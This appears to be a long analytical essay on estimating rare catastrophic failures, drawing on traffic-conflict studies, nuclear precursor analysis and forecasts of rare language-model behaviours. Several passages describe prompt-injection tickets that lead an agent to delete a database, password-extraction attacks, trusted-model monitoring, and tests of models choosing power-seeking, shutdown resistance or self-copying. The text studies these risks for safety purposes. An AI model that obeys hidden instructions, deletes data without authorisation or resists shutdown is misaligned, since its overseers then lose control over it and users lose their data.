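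Parulekar and Liu instead applied a form of subset simulation to the models' internal states. They could do this because a model gives every token a numerical score, which let them measure how far the chosen token's score was from the highest. Their method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the recombination method did better when underestimates counted much more, as they might for a catastrophe, because it tended to overestimate. Some of their method's worst underestimates came from misjudging how common extreme internal states are, a problem that also arose in predicting rare explosions from tests near the average threshold.

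The Center reorganised its research in 2025 around outperforming random sampling, as its post *Competing with sampling* explains. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved this for simple networks with random weights. The method starts with the average, spread and more detailed statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with four hidden layers, it used about as much computation as 5,695 samples and estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, whereas ordinary sampling with that many samples would do worse than always guessing zero.

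A random network hasn't been trained, so it can't contain a dangerous behaviour learned in training. The Center expects that treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate of its catastrophic behaviour. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem, and think that solving it will probably require information about how training shaped the network. Depth is also a difficulty, since the most detailed version of their method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

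If such estimates ever work for trained models, developers could use them to prevent failures as well as to measure their probability. Ordinary training can't correct a failure that never occurs during training, but a developer could adjust the model to lower the failure's estimated probability. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out a plan to keep adjusting the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Training might lower the estimate without making the catastrophe any less likely, so the estimator would have to stay accurate even when the model is trained against it.

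### From a harmful answer to a catastrophe

Every method in the laboratory needs a person or program to judge which outputs count as failures. If the judge misses half of the failures at random, the estimate is half what it should be. False alarms can distort the estimate much more. In the example with 500 samples, the 100 harmful answers have an average weight of 0.0005, while the 400 harmless ones have an average weight of 1.25. If the judge labels just one harmless answer of average weight as harmful, the estimate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 385. A tester should therefore read the highly weighted outputs that were labeled as failures before trusting the estimate.

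Some failures are hard to recognise even on a careful reading. A program can easily detect a DROP TABLE command, but it may not be able to tell whether the company still needs the table. The Center suggests that a weaker, trusted model could examine a stronger model's proposals if it had more time and could question the stronger model. This could work even if the weaker model caught only a small share of dangerous proposals, since a dangerous model would still be flagged more often than a harmless one. It would fail if the stronger model could propose catastrophic actions that the weaker model had no chance of recognising.

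A harmful output is also only part of a catastrophe. If an agent writes a command to delete the customer database, the company loses data only if the agent has the necessary credentials, nothing blocks the command and no usable backup exists. The elicitation probability doesn't account for these conditions. It can also understate the risk, because commands that look harmless individually may together cause lasting damage.

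Finally, the weights correct for the difference between the proposal and the original model, but not for the difference between a test and real use. If an agent behaves differently on a copy of the database than on the real one, even researchers with a perfect proposal and judge would learn only how often it fails on the copy.

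## Extrapolating from near misses measured on a scale

Importance sampling needs a version of the system that fails often. Another approach is to measure how close harmless events came to failure. If drivers at a junction often miss each other by a second and occasionally by half a second, an engineer can extrapolate from those frequencies to estimate how often drivers will crash. This requires no crash records, but it relies on an assumption about how the frequencies continue for misses closer than any recorded so far.

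### Extending the tail

*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with such estimates, uses only the most extreme measurements. A curve fitted to typical measurements says little about rare ones, as the tests on explosive charges showed. The theory applies to measurements that are independent and come from a single source. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which such measurements exceed a high threshold nearly follow one family of curves, the *generalised Pareto distribution*. If a measurement exceeds the threshold, the chance that it does so by more than *y* is

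(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)<sup>−1/*ξ*</sup>

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape. As *ξ* approaches zero, this becomes *e*<sup>−*y*/*σ*</sup>, so every further step of the same size reduces the frequency by the same factor. If *ξ* is positive, the frequency falls more slowly. If it is negative, the tail has an end that no measurement can pass.

For road traffic, the measurement can be the *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 encounters with a time below 1.5 seconds, and 100 of these are below 1 second. If *ξ* is zero, about 10 of the 1,000 encounters should fall below half a second and one should end in a crash. If *ξ* is 0.2, about six should end in a crash. If *ξ* is −0.2, the tail ends at 0.15 seconds, so the curve predicts no crashes in any number of encounters.

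With 1,000 encounters, the engineer could probably tell these curves apart, because they predict about 10, 21 and 1 encounters below half a second. With 50 encounters, all three predict one or fewer, so the engineer could hardly tell them apart. The theory also doesn't determine how high the threshold must be. A low threshold includes ordinary encounters that don't belong to the tail, and a high one leaves too few to fit.

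### Predicting crashes at road junctions

Crashes are common enough for engineers to check such predictions. In *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed traffic for eight hours at each of several Indiana intersections with traffic lights. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another, on a crossing path, reaching it. A time of zero means a collision. They excluded four sites with too few short times. At the other 12, they fitted the tail of a probability distribution to the shortest times from each quarter of an hour, then compared the resulting predictions with four years of recorded daytime right-angle crashes.

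Some predictions were close, such as 6.5 crashes where there had been 6, and 9.6 where there had been 7. Songchitruksa and Tarko counted seven of the 12 predictions as statistically consistent with the crash records. But the method predicted practically no crashes at six sites, and five of those had recorded 16 crashes in total. The predictions were also very uncertain. At the site with 6 crashes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 169, so the close match may have been partly luck. A simulation suggested that a few weeks of filming would give estimates about as precise as those from three years of crash records.

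The worst error was at an intersection with 7 recorded crashes, where the method predicted 387. Queues there often backed up across the junction, and other cars passed close behind the slow ones. A one-second gap behind a crawling car is much less dangerous than the same gap behind a car that has run a red light, but the model didn't distinguish between them. Songchitruksa and Tarko had already discarded the slowest crossings at this site, but that didn't solve the problem. At another site with 7 recorded crashes, the method predicted none. It had rained there during the afternoon rush hour and the gaps had grown longer, perhaps because drivers took more care, so the eight hours observed may not have been representative of the four years.

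In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) replaced the filming with simulated traffic, which would let planners assess a junction before building it. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each of five junctions in Leeds, using a driver model that had learned from more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. Their predictions fell within the 95% range of the police record for all five junctions when they fitted a tail to each hour separately and averaged the results, but for only three when they pooled the five hours before fitting. For one junction with one recorded crash a year, the first method predicted 1.8 crashes a year and the second predicted 0.01 from the same simulated traffic.

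This was a lenient test, because police had recorded only 17 crashes at the five junctions in three years. At a junction with one crash a year, any prediction from 0.2 to 2.9 counted as a success. Even so, a standard simulator with rule-based drivers failed at every junction. Counting the learned drivers' simulated crashes also failed at all five, giving 47,304 crashes a year at a junction that had fewer than three, and none at three of the others. Liu and colleagues think this is because the driver model had learned from plenty of near misses but hardly any crashes. A simulator that is realistic up to the near miss can therefore still predict catastrophes very badly.

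### The argument for learning from what did not happen

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, argue that crash prediction must learn from "what did not happen". Crashes are so rare and depend so much on chance that a model trained only on them learns little. Li and colleagues would add near misses, including simulated ones that show how an ordinary scene could have gone wrong if, say, a driver had braked later on a slippery road. They would choose cases in which a model estimates a high probability of a crash, and they show mathematically that such cases can make risk estimates more precise. But if the model misjudges which near misses could have become crashes, adding more of them will make a wrong estimate look more certain.

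Li and colleagues are sceptical of extrapolating from near misses with extreme value theory, because its assumptions about the shape of the tail are strong and hard to verify. Many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers don't agree on what a time between 1 and 2.5 seconds means. Li and colleagues consider such measures reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. The Indiana results are consistent with this. When the site with the queues was left out, the correlation between predicted and recorded crashes was 0.93, even though about half of the predictions were practically zero.

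They compare crash risk to a field with a billion keys and one landmine, which explodes only when someone tries the key that matches it. I think this comparison undermines their proposal. A key that almost matches has no effect, so there are no near misses to learn from, real or simulated. For hazards like that, analysts have to rely on precursors that aren't measured on a scale, if there are any.

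### A scale for language models

A query to a language model can be placed on a scale by its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer, even if all its answers so far have been harmless. A single answer has no measure comparable to time to collision. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the elicitation probabilities of tested queries to forecast the highest one among many untested queries.

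They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p*, but unlike *p* it has no upper or lower limit. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores have a tail of the simplest kind, with *ξ* equal to zero. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, then for high scores

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

which is a straight line with a negative slope *a*. They fit it to the ten highest scores in the test set. To find the score that one query in *n* will exceed, they set *S* to 1/*n*, which gives *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore raises the score by the same amount.

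Suppose the line passes through a score of −1.5 at 100 queries and −1.2 at 1,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 1.1% and 3.6%. The score rises by 0.3 for each tenfold increase in queries, so it should reach −0.9 at 10,000 queries and −0.6 at 100,000. The formula *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)) converts these scores to probabilities of 8.5% and 16%. A developer who has tested 1,000 queries and found few or none with a probability above 3.6% should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the harmful answer about one time in six.

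The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If the score at 1,000 queries had been −1.1 instead of −1.2, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 26%. The same error in the score changes a probability by a much larger factor when the probability is tiny. Raising the score by 0.1 turns 16% into 19%, but it makes a probability of one in 500 million about seven times as large.

Extreme value theory allows other tail shapes, so the straight line is an additional assumption. Jones and colleagues support it by analogy with language models, which improve regularly with more training. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they suggest its results might improve just as regularly. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but only tests can show whether it works.

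### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude and the corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then calculated the probability that each query would produce one particular harmful sentence. From the probabilities for 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

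The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases. A baseline forecast fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −log *p* is log-normal. It was too low in 72% of cases, probably because it used typical queries to predict extreme ones.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger test sets reduced the average error, from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 20 with 1,000.

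The method can also forecast how many queries will exceed a chosen elicitation probability. When Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence, these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six, compared with several thousand for the baseline.

In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained the key word, which meant sampling each query at least 100 times. They looked at cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but at least one later query did. The forecast gave warning in 75% of these cases. Angell and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities by importance sampling instead of repeated sampling, then applying extreme value theory in a similar way.

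Another experiment tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The model answered 107 multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 sets of instructions about its role and personality. The elicitation probability was the chance that it picked the misaligned option. Across all three behaviours, forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline.

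The advantage was smaller where forecasts matter most, when no instructions in the test set had pushed the probability above 50%. The average error in those cases was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues averaged over groups of ten questions, the baseline was slightly better by this measure. They also caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in open-ended situations. An agent that says it would accept a shutdown might still delete a database during a long task. Measuring the probability of that deletion would mean repeating the whole task many times.

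The forecasts of the highest probability covered at most 900 times as many queries as the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at much larger scales, since a billion queries is only a little further along a logarithmic axis. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, and their tests that started from 1,000 queries all covered fewer than three. A slight bend in the line that makes little difference after three steps could make a large difference after six.

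### Forecasts that came out too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on toxic prompts that real people had sent to chatbots, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. They tried eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast of the highest failure probability was too low for every one. In an example they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 2,050, only about eight times as many. The forecast was about 60 times too low.

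This is the opposite of what Jones and colleagues usually found. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis explains how both can happen. The fitting procedure treats the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is rarer than that on average. The fitted line therefore tends to climb too fast, making forecasts too high even when the true tail is straight. This bias may partly explain why Jones and colleagues found a low share of underestimates, in which case that low share isn't a dependable safety margin. The forecast can still be far too low if the true scores climb faster and faster, or if the test set is missing a rare kind of query.

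To study missing queries, Schwarzer and Niekum instructed a small model to keep a password secret and gave it prompts designed to extract the password. Most prompts came from ordinary templates, but an automated attack had optimised about 0.3% of them. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the optimised ones, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast was therefore based on the weaker attacks and tended to underestimate the worst attack in deployment.

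To solve this, Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold and made the worst leak far less likely. But the training prompts included the same kind of optimised attack, so the result doesn't show that retraining would help against an unknown kind of attack.

Researchers can sometimes observe the extreme behaviour directly instead of extrapolating to it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use subset simulation to move step by step towards prompts that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their scale is the length of the answer, so they need only the model's answers. However, they use an artificial distribution of prompts, and they warn that the resulting probabilities don't show how often the behaviour would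 happen in real use. The method also requires deliberately causing the failure, which is fine for a rambling answer but not for a deletion on a live system.

### Whether the catastrophe lies on the same tail

All of these forecasts assume that the catastrophe is a more extreme version of the near misses. Suppose the company with the ungated databases uses its agent to handle support tickets. The company tests the agent on 1,000 tickets and, for each one, measures the probability that the agent will respond with a command to delete the customer table. The scores follow the line in the earlier example, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 tickets is 16%. The highest scores all come from tickets with confusing table names.

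Now suppose that one ticket in 20,000 contains a hidden instruction from an attacker to delete the table, and that the agent obeys it 90% of the time. The test had a 95% chance of including no such ticket, but 100,000 tickets will include about five. The true worst case is therefore at least 90%, and the attacks will probably cause four or five deletion commands. The line may still fit the test scores perfectly, because it describes confusion over names, and the attacks work in a different way.

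The assumption can also fail in the other direction, as it did at the Indiana intersection with the queues, where many of the near misses had little to do with the crashes. In *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson and Rootzen (2014) used extreme value theory to check data from a study that had recorded 100 cars in everyday use. They found a severe discrepancy between the crashes in which a driver hit the car in front and the near misses of the same type. They warn that how researchers select near misses can introduce bias. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* found near misses useful for studying moderate and high-severity events, but left their validity for extreme crashes to future research.

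### How a developer could check

A developer can start by reading the inputs with the highest scores and sorting them by cause. Songchitruksa and Tarko similarly identified slow-moving queues from the time each vehicle took to cross a spot. If some tickets score highly because of confusing names and others because of hidden instructions, the developer should fit a separate tail to each group. Adding the expected number of failures from each group then gives a total for both causes.

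Refitting the line to different numbers of scores can also reveal a problem. If the ten highest scores give a forecast of 16% and the 50 highest give 3%, a single straight line doesn't describe the tail. Liu and colleagues made a similar check by looking for a threshold around which the fitted shape stayed roughly constant. The developer can also score 100,000 queries, make a forecast from 1,000 of them and see whether it predicts the rest. Success supports the method up to 100,000 queries, but not up to a billion.

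These checks can't detect a cause that is absent from the data, so the developer also needs to look for such causes. Security testers could write 100 tickets with different hidden instructions and measure the agent's scores on a copy of the database. Scores far above the line would show that the original forecast had left out a separate danger. To turn these scores into a forecast, the developer would need to know how often such tickets arrive. The rate in past logs may be too low, because attackers can send more of these tickets once they find that the instructions work.

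Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure scores after release, so that the forecast accounts for new kinds of query. For the company's agent, this would mean scoring each ticket on a copy of the database before letting the agent act on the real one. If the agent behaved the same way on both, the company could immediately spot and block a ticket with a 90% chance of causing a deletion.

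## Precursor analysis in nuclear power and other industries

Many steps on the way to a catastrophe are all-or-nothing. For example, an emergency pump either starts or doesn't, and an agent either holds a production credential or doesn't. An analyst can still estimate how close such an event came to catastrophe by listing what else would have had to go wrong and working out how probable that was. The result is the *conditional catastrophe probability*, the probability that the precursor would have led to a catastrophe. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to calculate this probability for events at American power reactors. The programme counts core damage, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and starts to break down, as the catastrophe.

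### From a plant's report to a probability

The law requires nuclear plants to report every failure or degradation of a safety function. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, points out that plants almost always comply, because NRC inspectors work permanently at each plant and penalties are severe. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor reads 100 to 200 reports a year and discards about 85% of them, keeping those that involve, for instance, a loss of outside power or the failure of an emergency cooling system. An analyst dismisses some of the remaining reports using a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions, and runs the others through a detailed risk model of the plant.

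The model relies on *event trees*. Each tree starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, and splits at every safety system into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. The risk of core damage is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in it. In an example from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, this risk is 3.8 in 100,000 per year for one reactor.

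To assess a real event, the analyst sets whatever failed to "failed", which gives it a probability of 1, and leaves everything else at its usual probability. Suppose a reactor loses outside power while one of its two emergency generators is out of order. The other has a 6.4% chance of failing, an early estimate for American plants that appears in ACRS (1983), the minutes of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Suppose also that the operators have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. The conditional probability of core damage is

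1 × 0.064 × 0.1 = 0.0064

If both generators had been in order beforehand, it would have been 0.064 × 0.064 × 0.1, or about 0.0004.

Engineers often find a safety system broken when no emergency has required it. The analyst then estimates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. For example, if a backup generator was out of order for 30 days, and outside power fails once in 30 years on average, there was a 0.27% chance of a power failure in that time. If the probability of core damage after a power failure is 0.0064 with the generator broken and 0.0004 with it working, the fault raised the probability of core damage by 0.0027 × (0.0064 − 0.0004), or about 1.6 in 100,000.

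Now suppose the second generator was off for maintenance during five of those days. In that time, only the operators could have kept a power failure from leading to core damage. Those five days add about 4.5 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage, nearly three times as much as the whole month with one generator broken. NRC analysts therefore search the plant's other reports for overlapping faults.

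The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage given that event is at least one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor important if that probability is at least one in 10,000, and significant if it is at least one in 1,000. It includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list dates from 2002. That February, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio inspected the nozzles that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*, three nozzles had cracks that let coolant leak out. Boric acid from the leak had eaten a cavity through the lid's structural steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

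Although nothing had burst, the NRC estimated the increase in the probability of core damage at 0.006, or 1 in 167. Its analysis combined the corrosion with other faults discovered at different times. Debris could have blocked the sump used to recirculate cooling water after a leak, and the emergency pumps could have failed while recirculating it. The plant would have needed both the sump and the pumps if the lid had given way, so assessing each fault separately would have missed much of the danger.

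### The first national estimate

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, were the first to apply the method to a whole country's reactors. They selected 529 of about 19,400 event reports for 1969–1979 for detailed review and identified 169 precursors, of which 52 had a conditional probability of at least one in 1,000. They divided the sum of those 52 probabilities by 432 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for a year) and estimated the rate of severe core damage at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the roughly 70 reactors then running in the United States would have had a severe accident every three to eight years.

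About half of the estimate came from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which actually damaged the core and therefore counted as 1. Two other events contributed most of the rest. At Browns Ferry in 1975, an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems. At Rancho Seco in 1978, an electrical failure misled operators about the water level in the steam generators, which then boiled dry. The NRC now lists these two events at 0.4 and 0.3, which would make the three events together almost nine-tenths of the upper estimate.

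*Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983) reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, calculated that the estimate was about 30 times too high. The institute argued that the event trees left out equipment that could have prevented core damage and that some of the failures were irrelevant. But it also gave plants credit for improvements made after Three Mile Island, and it added operating years up to 1982 without adding the precursors that occurred in those years. Its lower figure therefore partly reflects the risk in 1982 rather than in the 1970s.

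Much of the remaining disagreement was about repairs. Minarick and Kukielka multiplied each failure by the chance that nobody would repair it in time, which they set at 0.1 if operators could do so from the control room, 0.5 if someone had to go to the equipment and 1 if a quick repair was impossible. The industry's reviewers changed some of the 1s to 0.5, 0.1 or even 0.01. These were engineering judgements that couldn't be settled from the event reports. After the reviews, the NRC's contractors lowered their estimate only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 in 1,000.

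The later record allows a rough check. American power reactors have since run for about 4,500 reactor-years without core damage, while the revised rate predicts between 6 and 16 core-damage accidents in that time. Either the changes after Three Mile Island greatly reduced the risk or the estimate was too high, and the record isn't enough to tell which. For 1980–1981, Sattison gives a precursor estimate of 1.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year. That rate predicts 0.7 accidents over the 4,500 reactor-years, which fits the record well.

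Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, considered the overall rate of core damage the programme's least reliable result. Results further along an event tree depend more on calculation and less on observation. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, found the method reasonable for ranking events but recommended treating the overall rate only as a rough indicator of past performance. They worked for the company that had carried out much of the study they were reviewing.

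Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the combined risk, so one more or one fewer such event would change the total substantially.

### What the event tree adds

Suppose 200 similar systems each run for five years without an accident and report three precursors, with conditional catastrophe probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.0005. The estimated accident rate is

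(0.001 + 0.01 + 0.0005) / 1,000 = 0.0000115

or about 1.2 in 100,000 per system-year. For the same 1,000 accident-free years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000, which is 260 times higher. The Jeffreys estimate, a fairer comparison because it is also a best guess, is about 1 in 2,000, which is still more than 40 times higher.

The extra precision comes from the event trees. For example, if two barriers remained after the precursor and each fails in about 3% of tests, engineers might multiply 0.03 by 0.03 to get roughly 0.001. A thousand tests of each barrier would measure the 3% quite well. But the multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently, and the result covers only the accident paths included in the event trees.

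The accident-free record is only weak evidence that these figures are right. Even if all three conditional probabilities were 50 times too low, and the true values were 0.05, 0.5 and 0.025, the systems would have had a 46% chance of getting through all three precursors without an accident.

### Double counting, missing events and shared causes

Adding up precursors can count the same danger more than once. Suppose a reactor has a single emergency generator, which is out of order 2% of the time, and outside power fails once in ten years. If core damage follows whenever both are unavailable, the true accident rate is 0.1 × 0.02 per year, or 2 per 1,000 reactor-years. In 1,000 reactor-years there will be about 100 power failures, and an analyst who gives each a 2% conditional probability of core damage gets a total of 2. The generators will also be out of order for 20 of those years, when power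 would be expected to fail twice, so assessing each generator fault adds another 2. If the analyst also counts the two real accidents, the total is 6, three times the true number.

Minarick and Kukielka acknowledged that their figure could be up to three times too high, and some NRC staff suspected that the overcounting was worse. Their remedy was to divide each accident path into a part that analysts observe and a part that they calculate. In the example, the analyst could get the right answer, 2, by counting only power failures. Analysts must choose the division before seeing the events, because choosing it afterwards could bias the result.

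Precursor studies can also underestimate risk by missing events. When Minarick and Kukielka's team rechecked a tenth of the event reports, they found four more potential precursors and estimated that they had caught 83% of them. The study also gave a low probability to an event at Davis-Besse that resembled the Three Mile Island accident. Minarick told the advisory committee that this was because the plant's report contained too little information about the emergency cooling. In 1990, according to Sattison, the programme identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked information.

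A complete list of events doesn't help if the event tree lacks the path an accident would take. The first trees started from only four kinds of disturbance. Minogue wrote that Rancho Seco arguably represented a new class of accident, and that risk models did not deal well with operators taking a wrong action, as operators did at Three Mile Island. Overcounting raises the estimate and omissions lower it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

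Barriers can also fail together because of a shared cause. In November 1975, resin beads got into the water supply at the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin and clogged the intake strainers of its emergency feedwater pumps, including the backup that ran on steam instead of electricity. A similar blockage had occurred at Point Beach the year before. The NRC lists both events with a conditional core damage probability of 0.03. Engineers can learn little about such failures by testing pumps individually, so precursor reports are particularly valuable here.

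### Learning from a barrier that held

A near miss can seem to be both bad and good news. It suggests that precursors are common, because one happened, but also that the remaining barriers are strong, because they held. Bier and Mosleh discussed this problem in 1990. A Bayesian model can handle it by treating the frequency of precursors and the probability that a precursor leads to catastrophe as two uncertain quantities and updating both.

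Suppose engineers start with beliefs equivalent to having seen one precursor in 100 years and one catastrophe in ten precursors. Their estimate of the catastrophe rate is 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000 per year. After another 100 years without a precursor, it falls to 1/200 × 1/10, or 1 in 2,000. If those years instead include one harmless precursor, it becomes 2/200 × 1/11, or 1 in 1,100, so the near miss is bad news compared with seeing no precursor. A catastrophe would have raised the estimate to 1 in 550. The model also counts each observation only once.

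Analysts can also use Bayesian models to learn about dependence between barriers. In 1998, Yi and Bier proposed representing this dependence with *copulas*, functions that link the probability distributions of separate quantities. For instance, if a pump fails more often than expected in routine tests, engineers should also raise their estimate of how often it would fail in an accident.

A simpler example shows that a single event can be evidence of a shared cause. Suppose that two pumps each fail in 1% of starts. Engineers are 90% sure that the failures are independent, in which case the pumps fail together once in 10,000 starts. They see a 10% chance that a shared weakness also disables both pumps about once in 1,000 starts. Their combined estimate is 2 joint failures in 10,000 starts. If the pumps then fail together in one of 1,000 tests, the probability of a shared weakness rises to 31%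 and the estimate doubles to about 4 in 10,000. An event tree that multiplied 1% by 1% would still give 1 in 10,000.

This only partly answers the objection about dependence, because the result still relies on the initial 10%, which nobody measured. Engineers who had ruled out a shared weakness from the start would have learned nothing from the double failure.

### Heinrich's triangle

Outside nuclear power, many safety managers have used a much simpler rule, that a company can prevent major accidents by reducing minor ones. The rule is based on a ratio published in 1931 by Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. He wrote that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. The ratio is drawn as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check it.

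The rule works only if minor and major accidents have the same causes. Suppose a chemical plant has 300 minor accidents a year, made up of 290 slips and falls and ten small gas leaks, and only the leaks can lead to an explosion. Halving the slips and falls would reduce minor accidents by 48% but leave the risk of an explosion unchanged. An event tree avoids this mistake because it assigns each type of event its own conditional probability of leading to an explosion, which is zero for slips and falls.

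Something similar happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. In Finland, Saloniemi and Oksanen reported in 1998 that construction deaths tended to be more frequent in years with fewer non-fatal accidents. This counts against using non-fatal accidents to predict deaths, but it doesn't show that they prevent deaths, since changes in reporting could produce the same pattern.

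The ratio of near misses to accidents also varies greatly with the industry and the definition of a near miss. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, a forum post about global risks, collects estimates from 50 to 3,000 near misses per accident and uses a ratio of 100 for nuclear war.

### Near misses in the Cold War

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire it and another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

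A historian could draw an event tree for either case. For the submarine, the branches would include whether the captain fires without Arkhipov's objection, whether the United States replies with nuclear weapons and whether the two sides then stop. But the probabilities would be hard to estimate. Engineers can measure how often a diesel generator fails by starting it a thousand times, but nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis. One expert might put the chance of war at 5% and another at 50%, and no test could decide between them. The historian would also have to judge whether Petrov's caution was luck or a barrier that worked as its designers intended.

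In a discussion of the forum post, one reader calculated how much such judgements matter, assuming that the world spends 63 years of each century in a cold war. If there is one near miss a year and one in 100 leads to nuclear war, the expected number of wars per century is 0.63. If there is one near miss every ten years and one in 3,000 leads to war, the expected number is 0.002, about 300 times smaller.

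Counting near misses doesn't solve this. Suppose there were 20 comparable near misses in 45 years and none led to war. The 95% upper limit on the probability that such a near miss leads to war is then 14%, which at the same rate of near misses allows an annual risk of up to about 6%. The 45 years without war give practically the same limit without any data on near misses. To lower this limit, an analyst needs separate evidence that most near misses were far from war, which for the Cold War comes largely from judgement.

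### Event trees for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts these methods to general-purpose AI. *Probabilistic risk assessment* is the practice of tracing the paths to an accident and estimating their likelihood and severity. The NRC's event trees are one form of it. In the AI version, assessors trace causal paths from a system's abilities to harm in society and document their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines their estimates into a report card.

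Because data on past failures are scarce, assessors choose a band for each probability, such as an order of magnitude, instead of an exact number. This avoids false precision, but the uncertainty grows with each step on the path to a catastrophe. If the probabilities of three steps could each lie anywhere in a tenfold band, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. Such an estimate may still help a developer compare risks and find weak assumptions, but it can't show that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million rather than one in 1,000.

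The NRC's programme took about 15 years to progress from two generic sets of event trees to 75 models of individual plants. AI developers have no comparable standard set, but a company can draw a tree for a narrow hazard. The company with the ungated databases could start one with an agent that sends a DROP TABLE command to production without approval, as two of its agents did. For a catastrophe to follow, the agent must also choose the wrong table, and the company must then fail to restore it from a backup. Suppose that agents choose the wrong table once in 200 commands in tests on a copy, and that one in 20 restoration drills fails. The conditional catastrophe probability of such a command is then

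1/200 × 1/20 = 1 in 4,000

The company can measure both failure rates, but the first measurement is valid only if agents treat the copy like the real database. The company must also check that the two failures are independent. At PocketOS, the command that deleted the database also deleted the backups. If one command could delete both here, the backups would offer no protection and the probability would be 1 in 200.

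Human approval is another barrier a company can test, by planting harmful commands among ordinary ones and counting how many of the harmful ones reviewers approve. Anthropic's figures measure how often users run agents without approvals, but not how well approval works when it is used.

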